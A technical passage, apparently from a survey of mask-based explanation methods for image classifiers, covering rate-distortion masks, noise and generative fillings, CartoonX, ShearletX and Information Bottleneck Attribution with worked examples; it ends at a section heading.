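*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses this weaker kind of answer, a set from which we cannot drop any single component. We can find such sets in polynomial time for decision trees and several other families of classifiers. The paper's experiments support their practical value, but the three-input example shows that they can be bad in the worst case. The 2022 work on trees also shows that we can find even the smallest set in polynomial time if each branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree.

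Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare explanations of one decision with explanations of a model's behaviour as a whole. For single decisions their results are negative, and they show that no bounded approximation of the smallest set is possible even under very simple assumptions. For the model as a whole, they average the probability of survival over all inputs:

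V(S) = average over x of P( f(z) = f(x) given that z agrees with x on S )

V(S) is the chance that two random inputs that agree on S receive the same label. Within a group of inputs that agree on S, this chance is the sum of the squared class proportions. Keeping more features splits the group into subgroups, and the average of this sum over the subgroups is never lower than the sum for the whole group. V(S) therefore never falls as S grows, even when the value for a single input does. In the three-input example, V(S) rises from 0.53 with nothing kept to 0.56, 0.63 and 1 as features are added.

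The gains in this example grow with each added feature. This property is called supermodularity, and Bassan and colleagues prove that the global function has it. It allows a polynomial-time algorithm to find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, for any black-box model, as long as a fixed finite dataset is used in place of the true distribution. Bassan and colleagues also find, in polynomial time, sets that contain no smaller valid set.

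This is useful for a table of loan applications, where the third column means the same thing in every row, but it helps little with photographs. The pixel in a given position shows sky in one image and fur in the next, so a fixed set of positions doesn't explain any particular decision. Two photographs in a finite dataset will also rarely agree exactly on even a few pixels. Conditioning on those pixels then leaves only the original image, so almost any small set trivially keeps the prediction.

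A related problem is to find the smallest set of features that could flip the decision if their values changed. Bassan and colleagues report from earlier work that this can be solved in polynomial time for a single decision tree but is NP-hard for neural networks. We therefore cannot expect a guaranteed answer to this problem for a large network either.

### Replacing the set with a continuous mask

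Macdonald and colleagues respond to the hardness results with a heuristic. They replace the set S with a continuous mask m and the number of components with the sum of the mask values:

minimise D(m) + β Σ mᵢ, with every mᵢ between 0 and 1

If all mask values are 0 or 1, this sum equals |S|. Allowing values in between makes gradient descent possible, but a mask with such values no longer represents a set.

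We can solve the problem by hand for a score with a single input, Φ(x) = wx, and noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The distortion is ½w²(1−m)²(1+x²), and setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

m = 1 − β / [w²(1+x²)], or 0 if this is negative

With β = 0.05 and x = 1, a weight of w = 1 gives a mask value of 0.975, a weight of 0.2 gives 0.375, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0. The penalty removes weak inputs and leaves moderately useful ones partly hidden. A mask value of 0.375 means that raising it further would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the distortion. It is not the probability that the input matters. In larger models the inputs interact, so no formula this simple gives the mask values.

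To turn the mask back into a set, we sort the components by mask value, keep the top ones, and measure the distortion by sampling. Macdonald and colleagues do this for every set size to estimate the rate-distortion curve, using 512 noise samples per MNIST image and 64 per image from STL-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. With 64 samples, an estimated survival probability of 0.9 has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for an average over many images, but a claim about one image needs more samples.

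### Passing means and variances through the network

Fitting the mask requires the expected distortion at every step. A standard identity splits it into bias and variance:

D(m) = ½ [Φ(x) − mean of Φ(y)]² + ½ · variance of Φ(y)

The bias term is large if the noise shifts the score on average, and the variance term is large if the score varies between draws of the noise. Both must be small for a mask to have low distortion. In the Boolean example with only x₁ kept, the output has mean 3/4 and variance 3/16, so the two terms are 1/32 and 3/32, which add up to the 1/8 in the table.

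Only the mean and variance of the score are therefore needed. Macdonald and colleagues approximate them without sampling, using assumed density filtering. They treat the activations entering each layer as normally distributed, calculate the mean and variance of its output, and replace the output's true distribution with a normal one that has that mean and variance.

At the input, component i has mean mᵢxᵢ + (1−mᵢ)μᵢ, where μᵢ is the mean of the noise, and its variance is (1−mᵢ)² times that of the noise. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns a mean μ into Wμ + b and a covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, with no approximation. The difficulty comes from ReLU. For a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ before ReLU, let η = μ/σ, and let f and F be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then

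mean after ReLU = σ f(η) + μ F(η)

variance after ReLU = μσ f(η) + (σ² + μ²) F(η) − (mean after ReLU)²

For μ = 0 and σ = 1 this gives a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Both values are exact if the input is normal, but the normal approximation of the output has the wrong shape. After ReLU, half of the values are exactly 0 and none are negative, whereas the normal distribution passed to the next layer has about a quarter of its mass below 0. Such errors can accumulate over many layers. Running the original network on sampled noise with the final mask is a quick way to check the total error.

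These formulas give the variance of each neuron but not the covariances between neurons, for which no closed formula seems to exist. The diagonal version of the method ignores the covariances. It computes each variance after a linear layer by multiplying the incoming variances by the squared weights and adding the results, which can overestimate or underestimate the true variance. If two neurons carry the same noise with variance 1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the noise cancels and the true variance is 0, but the diagonal version gives 2. If the layer adds them, the true variance is 4, but the diagonal version still gives 2.

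The low-rank version keeps some of the correlations. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 components, so its full covariance matrix would have about 23 billion entries. Macdonald and colleagues approximate the input covariance as QQᵀ, where Q has only 30 columns, or about 4.5 million entries. A linear layer turns Q into WQ. At a ReLU layer, they multiply each row of Q by F(η), the probability that the neuron is active. They compute the variance only at the output. For a single neuron, this ReLU rule is less accurate than the diagonal one, giving a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34 when μ = 0 and σ = 1.

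The complete procedure, with the published settings, runs as follows:

1. Estimate the mean and the variance of every input component from the training data, or the mean and a rank-30 factor of the covariance. The normal distribution with these parameters is the reference noise.
2. Start with a mask value of 0.2 for every component.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the masked input, pass them through all layers, and add the penalty to the resulting distortion. The score is the raw score of the predicted class, before softmax.
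4. Obtain the gradient with respect to the mask by automatic differentiation and take a step downhill, with a momentum factor of 0.85. A line search shortens the step until the objective falls by enough.
5. Set any mask value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Return to step 3 until the mask settles.

Macdonald and colleagues set the trade-off weight β to 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for STL-10. They tuned these settings by grid search on a single image per dataset, so the values are only starting points. The distortion is in squared units of the raw score, so a network with larger scores needs a larger β to produce the same mask.

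The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network with 99% test accuracy. For a handwritten six, both versions of the method highlighted an area at the top of the digit that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight. The STL-10 classifier was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, with its max-pooling layers replaced by average-pooling and retrained to 93.5% accuracy. Average-pooling is linear, so the rule for linear layers covers it. On a photo of a dog, the low-rank version showed finer detail in the face than the diagonal one. These maps explain the modified network, however, and explaining a network with max-pooling would require a further approximation or a different way to estimate the distortion.

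Kolek and colleagues estimate the distortion by drawing noise samples and running the model on them, and they fit the mask by stochastic gradient descent. This works for any differentiable model and any noise we can sample from, without special rules for each kind of layer, but the gradient is noisier and every step takes several runs of the model. Sampling is simpler for current architectures with attention and normalisation layers, because the formulas above cover only linear layers and ReLU. Kolek and colleagues also offer a version in which the mask stays binary but is random, and the optimisation adjusts the probability of keeping each component.

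### Fixing the size and ordering the components

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta avoid the choice of β by fixing the size of the mask, much as Fong and colleagues fix its area, and minimise the distortion:

minimise D(m), subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ k and every mᵢ between 0 and 1

They solve this with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for optimisation under constraints. Each iteration computes the gradient of the distortion and finds the k components where an increase in the mask would lower the distortion fastest. It forms a target mask v with 1 at these components and 0 elsewhere. If fewer than k components would lower the distortion, v contains only those. The current mask then moves part of the way towards the target:

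m ← m + η(v − m)

For example, if k = 2 and the gradient for four components is (−0.5, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3), the target is (1, 0, 0, 1). A mask that starts at zero and takes a step of η = ½ becomes (½, 0, 0, ½). The old mask and the target both satisfy the constraints, so every point between them does too, and the new mask needs no correction.

At iteration t the step size is 1/√(t+1), halved if necessary until the distortion falls. The algorithm stops after 2,000 iterations or when the sum of (mᵢ − vᵢ) times the gradient, which estimates how much improvement remains, drops below 10⁻⁷. In the MNIST example that Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta examined, the masks looked the same after 50 iterations as after 200. They report that this many iterations take seconds.

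The distortion is not a convex function of the mask, so the algorithm may stop at a mask that is only locally best. The constraint limits the sum of the mask values, not the number of components, so a solution for k = 100 could have 200 components at ½. The targets are sparse, which favours sparse masks when the algorithm takes few steps, but a user who needs exactly k components would still need to round the mask and measure the distortion again.

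In the original method, the value of β is a poor guide to the size of the mask. On MNIST, the published weight of 0.5 produced a mask most similar to the one for k = 100, about 13% of the 784 components. On STL-10, the weight of 0.05 corresponded to about k = 2,000, or 1.3% of the 150,528 components.

A mask fitted for one size often works poorly at others. In a photo of a monkey, small masks selected parts of the face and body, and larger ones added more of the body and the tail. To cover several sizes, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta fit a separate mask for each and average them. For STL-10 they used 15 sizes between 2,000 and 50,000 components. A component that appears in many of the masks gets a high average and comes early in the ordering. Components outside even the largest mask all get zero, so the ordering does not rank the remaining two thirds of the image.

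They also optimise the ordering directly, by minimising the average of the distortions after keeping the first component, the first two, and so on up to the first d−1. In the Boolean example, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ has distortions of 1/8 and 0, for an average of 1/16, and so does x₁, x₃, x₂. Starting with x₂ and then x₁ gives an average of 1/8, and starting with x₂ and then x₃ gives 1/4. The best orderings place x₁ first, followed by the two interchangeable inputs in either order.

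An ordering corresponds to a d × d permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. To use gradients, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta allow all matrices with nonnegative entries whose rows and columns sum to 1. The Frank-Wolfe target is then the permutation matrix that best matches the gradient, and finding it takes on the order of d³ operations. They sample 40 of the d−1 sizes at each iteration instead of evaluating all of them. For MNIST the matrix has about 615,000 entries, which is manageable. This version performed best there in their ordering test, but that test measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises. For STL-10 the matrix would have about 23 billion entries, so they did not run it there.

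An ordering also forces the sets for different sizes to be nested, but the smallest relevant sets may not be nested. Take the classifier (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND (x₄ OR x₅) AND (x₆ OR x₇)), with every input equal to 1 and fair-coin noise. The best single component to keep is x₃, which preserves the output with probability 0.67, against 0.64 for x₁ or x₂. The best pair is {1,2}, which preserves the output with certainty but does not contain x₃, so no ordering gives the best set at both sizes. If we care about a particular size or tolerance, we should fit the mask for it directly and use the ordering only to compare regions across sizes.

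## Choosing the noise and the image components it replaces

A mask fitted with one reference noise may be a poor answer under another. Suppose a model reads three pixels and computes the score

Φ(x) = (x₁ − x₂) + x₃

Pixels 1 and 2 are neighbours, so their difference measures the edge between them, while pixel 3 contributes its brightness. Over the dataset, brightness has mean 0 and variance 1. We want to explain the score of a grey patch whose three pixels all equal 0.5. We can keep either the pair or pixel 3 and replace the other. Distortion is again half the expected squared change in the score.

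| Replacement | Distortion if we keep pixel 3 | Distortion if we keep the pair | Better region to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0.125 | Pixel 3 |
| Independent Gaussian noise | 1 | 0.625 | The pair |
| Gaussian noise, correlation 0.9 between neighbours | 0.1 | 0.625 | Pixel 3 |

Independent noise nearly always creates an edge between pixels 1 and 2, which changes the score. A constant never creates an edge there, and correlated noise creates only faint ones. The model depends on the pair, because an edge there would change its score. Whether a map should show this depends on whether we want to know about arbitrary changes to the image or only about changes that are common in photographs.

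### Five kinds of replacement

| Replacement | Question it answers | Distance from training images | Sign of a bad choice in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Does the decision survive if the region has this colour? | Far: flat patches with hard edges | Parts of the object that already have this colour are missing |
| Blur | Does the decision depend on fine detail here? | Nearer: colours and large shapes remain | Large objects barely appear, and specks appear elsewhere |
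| Independent Gaussian noise | Does the decision survive unrelated values in every pixel? | Far: neighbouring pixels no longer resemble each other | Scattered pixels and thin lines off the object |
| Gaussian noise with the data's covariance | Does the decision survive smooth random variation? | Nearer: soft patches, but with seams around the kept region | Relevance along the seams |
| Filling from a generative model | Does the decision survive other plausible content? | Nearest, if the generative model is good | Evidence that the generative model can restore is missing |

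Replacing part of a black sheep with constant black barely changes the image. A mask fitted with a penalty on every kept pixel therefore leaves out the wool, even if the classifier depends on it. Refitting the mask with constant white would expose the problem.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) ran Fong and Vedaldi's method with a weak size penalty and found that each replacement produced a different kind of artifact. Blur produced small patches and single pixels, and random noise produced lines away from the object.

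Gaussian noise with the data's covariance makes neighbouring pixels vary together, but an ordinary draw does not depend on the pixels we keep. Suppose two standardised neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 and the kept one has the value 2. An ordinary draw for the other has mean 0 and variance 1, so there will usually be a visible seam between them. If we condition the Gaussian on the kept pixel, the draw has mean 1.8 and variance 0.19, and the seam nearly disappears. The conditioned Gaussian still reproduces only means and covariances, so it can fill in smooth regions such as sky but not detailed structures such as an eye.

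There is little direct evidence on how much the covariance matters in practice. Macdonald and colleagues' low-rank maps show finer detail than their diagonal ones, but this may not come from the covariance, because the two versions also pass noise through the network differently.

### Fillings from a generative model

*In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (Heiß, Levie and colleagues, 2020) raises the same concern that noise tests the model on inputs unlike its training data. Chang and colleagues had already proposed addressing this by filling the gaps with content that is likely under a generative model, given the rest of the image.

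Their method, FIDO, fits a probability of keeping each pixel. In each of 300 steps, it draws a batch of binary masks from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels, and runs the classifier on the resulting images. It then adjusts the probabilities so that the class still scores high when few pixels are kept. The fitted probabilities form the map, which takes about a minute per image to compute on one GPU.

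Chang and colleagues compared six fillings on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet classifier. The generative models were a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. For the localisation error, they drew the smallest box around each map and counted how often it failed to match a human-drawn box around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped the image to the same box, enlarged the crop and classified it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (set to 0.05 if smaller) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower values are better on both measures.

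| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN gave the best saliency metric but the worst localisation. A fixed box in the centre of the image had a lower localisation error, 46.9%. In a separate test on 1,971 images, the GAN maps had the smallest share of their area outside the human-drawn boxes. These results suggest that the GAN maps lie mostly on the object but cover only part of it. Chang and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a classifier may need less than the whole object. The classifier may also use the surroundings. For one photo of a tench, the map included the net around the fish.

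But the maps may also be small because the GAN needs only part of an animal to redraw the rest. When Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability if the VAE or the GAN filled the gaps than if any other method did. They treat this as a sign of quality, but it also means the generative models restore evidence for the class. The saliency metric is more convincing because the crops contain no filled-in pixels, though they do contain all the original pixels inside the box, including those the map left out.

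The GAN alone does not explain the improvement. Chang and colleagues also combined it with the continuous masks of Fong and Vedaldi. These masks can leave pixels partly visible, but a generative model needs each pixel marked as either given or missing, so they used a threshold to decide which pixels to fill. On 1,000 images, the localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2% depending on the threshold, compared with 52.1% for FIDO with the same GAN.

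*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) avoids GANs in its own method because the reader can't tell whether the classifier ignored a missing region or the GAN put it back, as with the cow redrawn in the pasture. Users of generative fillings can check for this by looking at a sample of the filled images. If the object keeps reappearing in the gaps, the map shows which parts of the image the generative model needs to redraw it.

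More recent work uses better image generators, though mostly for purposes other than fitting a mask. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests finished maps with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. The test replaces 10% to 50% of the image, starting with the highest-scoring patches, with content from the class that the classifier ranked second. This measures how easily an edit can turn the image into a rival class, which is different from measuring the effect of removing evidence. The test works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, which excludes many fine-grained ones. It also scores patches of 16 × 16 pixels, because the model fills scattered single pixels poorly. When more than 50% of the image is replaced, the model often just adds a second object.

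*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for realistic fillings in fields where an implausible image makes an explanation less useful. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) applies the idea to LIME, a method that scores image segments by switching them on and off. The paper replaces LIME's usual filling, the segment's mean colour, with the output of LaMa, an inpainting network that does not use diffusion. The user can also enlarge the removed area, which can erase traces of the object at the border that LaMa might use to redraw the object.

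Compute is one obstacle to fitting masks with diffusion models. FIDO gave unsatisfactory maps with fewer than four masks per batch, so 300 fitting steps require at least 1,200 fillings per image. At 50 denoising steps per filling, this would take at least 60,000 passes through the diffusion model. A second obstacle is that diffusion models handle scattered pixels poorly, and nearly every mask is scattered early in the fit.

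### Masking something other than pixels

A mask can only select from the components we give it. In their general framework, Kolek and colleagues write the input as x = f(h), where h is a list of components and f rebuilds the input from them. The mask and the noise now act on h:

y = f(m⊙h + (1−m)⊙v)

The objective is otherwise the same as before. If the components are pixels, f is the identity. If h contains the coefficients of a Fourier or wavelet transform, f is the inverse transform. f may also be nonlinear. For example, if a classifier of points in the plane depends only on their direction from the origin, neither Cartesian coordinate alone preserves its output, but the angle in polar coordinates does.

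Heiß and colleagues used this freedom to explain a classifier of musical instruments. They took short recordings of single notes from the NSynth library and represented each note by the magnitude and phase of its frequencies. A GAN whose training had not fully converged generated the replacements. The map highlighted frequencies from 30 to 60 Hz for one guitar note and from 100 to 230 Hz for one bass note. It also marked many frequencies whose magnitude was close to zero. Heiß and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the absence of these frequencies. A mask fitted with zeros as replacements could not have shown this, because setting these frequencies to zero would hardly have changed the input.

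They then reduced the mask to two entries, one for all magnitudes and one for all phases, and fitted it to all notes of an instrument at once. The phase entry was at least 0.999 for eight of the ten instruments, including guitar, for which the magnitude entry was 0. For strings, the magnitude entry was 1 and the phase entry was 0. Both entries were low for mallet instruments (0.005 and 0.217), because even replacing everything changed the raw score little compared with the penalty. A trade-off weight that suits one class can therefore be too high for another.

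In their second application, Heiß and colleagues explained a network that estimates radio signal strength across a city. Its inputs are the transmitter location, a map with some buildings missing, and a few signal measurements. In one case the network correctly predicted a radio shadow behind a building missing from its map, and they wanted to know which inputs led to this prediction. They treated each building and each measurement as one component and chose the mask by matching pursuit instead of gradient descent. Matching pursuit starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the component that lowers the distortion most.

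They set unselected buildings to zero, but tried two replacements for unselected measurements. The first filled in all of them with predictions from a second network, which was given only the transmitter and the selected buildings. These predictions are too bright when buildings are missing, so the mask had to include dark measurements to correct them, and the most influential measurements were dark ones in the shadow of the missing building. The second filled in only a random 2.5% and set the rest to zero, and bright measurements just in front of the building became influential as well. The network and its input were the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the first map might conclude that the bright measurements had no influence.

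### CartoonX

CartoonX, the method of Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, masks the wavelet coefficients of an image. A wavelet coefficient measures how much the image changes at one position, in one direction and at one scale. Because flat areas can be represented with very few coefficients but fine detail requires many, a sparse mask tends to produce a picture with smooth areas and a few strong edges, like a cartoon.

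A row of four pixels with the values (9, 7, 2, 2) and the simplest wavelets, called Haar wavelets, are enough to follow the procedure:

1. Transform. The coefficients are (10, 6, 1.41, 0). The first stands for the overall brightness, the second for the difference between the left and right halves, and the last two for the differences within each half.
2. Mask. All mask values start at 1. Suppose that after some steps the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0).
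3. Replace. CartoonX draws Gaussian noise with the mean and standard deviation of the coefficients at the same scale. For the two fine coefficients both are 0.71, so a draw might be 0 and 1.41.
4. Invert. The new coefficients (10, 6, 0, 1.41) give the pixels (8, 8, 3, 1).
5. Optimise. The classifier runs on 64 such noisy images. A gradient step then lowers the average distortion plus the penalty on mask size. The procedure returns to step 3 and stops after 2,000 steps.
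6. Display. Inverting the masked coefficients without noise gives (8, 8, 2, 2), two flat areas with an edge between them.

This picture needs only two mask entries, while a pixel mask would need four. For real images, Kolek and colleagues used smoother wavelets with five scales and applied the same mask to all colour channels. They show the result in grey.

The result is a simplified image, and reading it as a heatmap leads to mistakes. A black area may still be relevant if it was already black in the photo. Blurry areas take few components to keep, so their presence is weak evidence that they matter. Sharp detail takes many more and stays only if it lowers the distortion. In a photo of a basketball player, CartoonX blurred the crowd but preserved the prediction "basketball", so the classifier did not need the crowd's details.

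Masking pixels and masking wavelets can also produce different explanations for the same classifier. For a photo of a snail, the pixel mask kept the inner shell and part of the head, while CartoonX kept the shell without the head. Kolek and colleagues take this to mean that the shell alone is enough for the classification. The pixel mask may have included the head because the optimisation stopped at a poor solution, or because independent pixel noise disturbs the classifier more than wavelet noise does.

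Kolek and colleagues explained 100 random ImageNet images with CartoonX, pixel masks and several established methods, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. They kept the highest-ranked coefficients, replaced the rest with noise, and plotted the distortion. Distortion fell fastest for CartoonX when few coefficients were kept. The test put the established methods at a disadvantage because it used the same type of noise with which CartoonX and the pixel masks were fitted. In the fairer comparison with pixel masks, CartoonX reached a lower distortion with a sparser mask at every trade-off weight they tried. However, one wavelet coefficient can cover many pixels, so the same number of wavelet coefficients and pixels can cover different areas of the image.

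Kolek and colleagues judged that Gaussian noise gave much more meaningful pictures than setting coefficients to zero, while four distortion measures gave similar pictures. With 16 noise samples per step, an explanation took 45 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for a pixel mask. *RW-Net* (2025) has since adapted the CartoonX objective to train a classifier of 3D point clouds from few examples.

### Artificial patterns and ShearletX

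A mask can add shapes that are not in the original image. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows a photo of a barn for which an unconstrained pixel mask produced the outlines of a second barn. The classifier recognises the masked image, but the explanation is useless because the evidence comes from the mask.

Smooth masks prevent this, but they also include whatever lies next to the relevant detail. Chang and colleagues recommend preserving the class instead of deleting it. A mask can delete a class by raising the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, whereas a preservation mask has to support one particular class, and evidence for that class is harder to create by accident. This helps but does not solve the problem, since the barn came from a preservation mask.

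ShearletX, the method of Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, moves the mask to shearlet coefficients. Shearlets are elongated filters at many scales and orientations, so they can represent a long edge with fewer coefficients than wavelets. The objective is

maximise over m: average over v of p_c( f(m⊙h + (1−m)⊙v) ) − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖f(m⊙h)‖₁

where p_c is the class probability and f the inverse shearlet transform. The noise is uniform, within one standard deviation of the mean for each scale and orientation. The last term is the spatial penalty, which adds up the absolute pixel values of the displayed explanation.

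The four-pixel row shows why the spatial penalty is useful. Keeping only the first wavelet coefficient gives the picture (5, 5, 5, 5). The mask size is only 1, but the pixel values sum to 20, as much as in the full image. CartoonX can therefore fill large areas with meaningless blur while barely increasing the mask size, and the spatial penalty removes this blur. The penalty is also larger for bright areas than for dark ones, so a bright region has to contribute more to the decision to stay in the picture. Kolek and colleagues also tested the penalty with wavelets instead of shearlets and call this version WaveletX.

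The hallucination score measures artificial patterns using an edge detector, run on both the photo and the explanation. It is the number of edge pixels found only in the explanation, divided by the number of edge pixels in the photo. A second score, conciseness-preciseness, divides the share of the class probability that survives masking by the share of image information that remains. This information is measured by entropy, by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, or by the same sum over the pixels.

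They compared four kinds of mask on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18 classifier:

| Mask | Artificial edges | Conciseness-preciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask without smoothing | Extremely many | Highest when measured by entropy |
| Smooth pixel mask, 20% of the area | Almost none | Below ShearletX on all three measures |
| WaveletX | Few | Below ShearletX on all three measures |
| ShearletX | Few, slightly fewer than WaveletX | High on all three measures |

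At a hallucination score of about 0.01, few artificial edges are visible. The second score favours ShearletX to some extent, because its objective rewards class probability and penalises pixel values directly, while the smooth mask has to keep a fixed share of the image. ShearletX is also slower, taking 54 seconds per explanation, compared with 8 for WaveletX and 12 for a smooth pixel mask. A 256 × 256 colour image has 49 shearlet coefficients per pixel and channel, so even a mask shared between the channels has 3.2 million entries.

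Kolek and colleagues also give a proof that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges. In a continuous image, coefficients shrink rapidly at fine scales wherever there is no edge, and multiplying them by mask values of at most 1 cannot make them shrink more slowly. But the proof assumes that transforming the masked image again returns exactly the masked coefficients. This is true for orthonormal wavelets, for which they prove a similar theorem, but generally not for a system with far more coefficients than pixels. The theorem also covers only the displayed explanation, not the noisy images that the classifier receives during fitting, which can contain any number of new edges. The measured hallucination scores are therefore better evidence than the proof.

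An explanation can contain an artificial pattern even if it adds no new edges. For example, erasing the bottom stroke of an E leaves an F, and all the edges of the F were already in the E except for a short piece where the erased stroke joined the stem. The same could happen when ShearletX explains a classifier's mistakes. For a photo of clothes hangers that a classifier labelled as a crab, the explanation shows a crab-like shape, which Kolek and colleagues interpret as what the classifier found in the hangers. Selecting only some of the hangers' edges could also have produced this shape. One could test this by removing only the selected edges from the full photo and checking whether the probability of "crab" falls.

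## Adding noise inside the network to count bits per image region

CartoonX and ShearletX transform an image before masking it. Information Bottleneck Attribution, by Schulz and colleagues, uses the classifier's hidden layers as the transform and masks the activations of one layer. It replaces as much of those activations with noise as it can while preserving the classifier's decision, then maps how many bits still pass through at each position. In a photo of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree received close to zero.

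Schulz and colleagues motivate the method with a map that highlights the train tracks in a photo of a locomotive. The classifier may rely on the tracks, or the map may be inaccurate. With earlier methods, a low score for the locomotive does not guarantee that the classifier does not need it.

### The procedure for one image

Let R be the activations of the chosen layer, with h × w positions and c channels, or k = hwc activations in all. The layer must keep a spatial layout, so that each position still corresponds to a place in the image. Schulz and colleagues use the layer conv3_4 in ResNet-50 and conv4_1 in VGG-16. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, both have 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, so k = 401,408. The procedure, with the published settings, runs as follows:

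1. Run the classifier on several thousand images and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every activation.
2. Give every activation a parameter α, starting at 5. The mask is λ = blur(sigmoid(α)), where sigmoid(α) = 1/(1+e^(−α)) keeps the values between 0 and 1, and the blur is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one position.
3. Make ten copies of the image's activations and mix each copy with its own noise, Z = λR + (1−λ)ε, where ε is drawn from N(μ,σ²).
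4. Run the remaining layers on the ten copies. The loss is the cross-entropy for the class we want to explain plus β times the sum of the KL terms of all k activations, with β = 10/k.
5. Update α with one step of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 1. Return to step 3 until ten steps are complete.
6. At each position, sum the KL terms over the channels and convert the result to bits. Enlarge the 28 × 28 map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.

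The classifier's weights never change. The KL term for each activation is given by the formula in the first section, with r = (R−μ)/σ. Suppose a position has only three channels, with r = 0, 2 and 1 and mask values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their KL terms are 0.46, 1.18 and 0.02 bits, which add up to 1.66 bits for the position. The published maps are in bits per pixel, and each position covers 8 × 8 pixels, so we divide by 64 to get 0.026 bits per pixel.

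Sarpong and Commey describe the fitted noise level as the attribution. Schulz and colleagues instead map the KL terms, which also depend on how unusual each activation is. Anyone comparing maps from different implementations should check which of the two each map shows.

### Matching the noise to the layer

Damping the signal while adding noise keeps the inputs to later layers on a familiar scale. At λ = 0.1, the noise has 81 times the variance of the remaining signal, but the mixture has a variance of 0.82, close to the variance of 1 that the next layer adapted to in training. Without damping, reaching the same ratio would require adding noise of variance 81 to an activation of variance 1, and the next layer would receive inputs of variance 82.

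The match is approximate. At λ = 0.5 the variance drops to 0.5, and the noise is independent across positions, whereas real activations at neighbouring positions resemble each other. As with independent pixel noise, the later layers therefore process patterns that no photograph would produce.

Schulz and colleagues published a software library, IBA, with versions for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The PyTorch documentation recommends about 10,000 images for estimating the means and standard deviations, and the TensorFlow documentation about 5,000. The network must be in evaluation mode, because components such as dropout behave differently during training. If we train the network further, we have to estimate the statistics again.

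The library also sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.01. Suppose an activation hardly ever varies, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and lies 0.1 above its mean in one image. Without the minimum, r = 100, and even a mask value of 0.1 gives the activation a score of 72 bits. With the minimum, r = 10 and the score is 0.7 bits.

Another default excludes activations that are nonzero in at most 1% of the images. The TensorFlow version of IBA sets these to zero and assigns them no information. Each ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the images, so an activation after a ReLU that responds to only a few classes could fall below this limit, and the map would then omit evidence specific to those classes. This is more likely in late layers, where activations tend to be more specialised.

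### Starting value, step size and blur

At α = 5 the mask value is 0.993, so almost the entire signal gets through. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the images correctly with this starting mask, the same as without the bottleneck. The fit therefore starts from the network's normal behaviour and removes information. If it started with pure noise, the network would not recognise anything at first, and the gradients would give little information about which activations matter.

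The starting value, learning rate and number of steps together allow the mask to go from almost fully open to almost closed. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at every step. Ten steps of size 1 can take α from 5 to about −5, which lowers the mask value from 0.993 to 0.007. With a learning rate of 0.1, α would only reach 4, and the mask would still pass 98% of the signal. Starting at α = 10 with a learning rate of 1 would leave the mask at about 0.5 after ten steps.

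In the first steps, we should expect nearly all mask values to fall. For large α, −ln(1−λ) is almost equal to α, so lowering α from 5 to 4 saves about 1 nat per activation. At β = 10/k, doing this for every activation reduces the loss by 10, while λ only drops to 0.982. The mask values separate later, once the noise is strong enough to affect the classification.

The blur prevents a grid pattern in the map. A 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2 reads only every second row and column, so three quarters of the positions have no effect on its output. The fit can fill these positions with noise without raising the cross-entropy. Pooling can have a similar effect. Schulz and colleagues found a grid in the map for an early layer of ResNet-50 when they used no blur, and a blur with a standard deviation of 2 removed it.

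Because the blur is part of the mask, it averages the gradients of neighbouring positions, so these rise and fall together. Blurring the finished map would hide the grid but leave the fit unchanged. The blur also limits the map's detail, because its standard deviation in the image is 8 pixels, the width of one position in a 28 × 28 layer.

Schulz and colleagues use ten copies because a gradient from a single noise sample would be less stable. They chose the settings by grid search, using a test that removes image tiles in the order of their scores. The settings therefore suit that test on these two networks, and ten steps may not be enough for the mask to converge.

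### Deriving the upper bound

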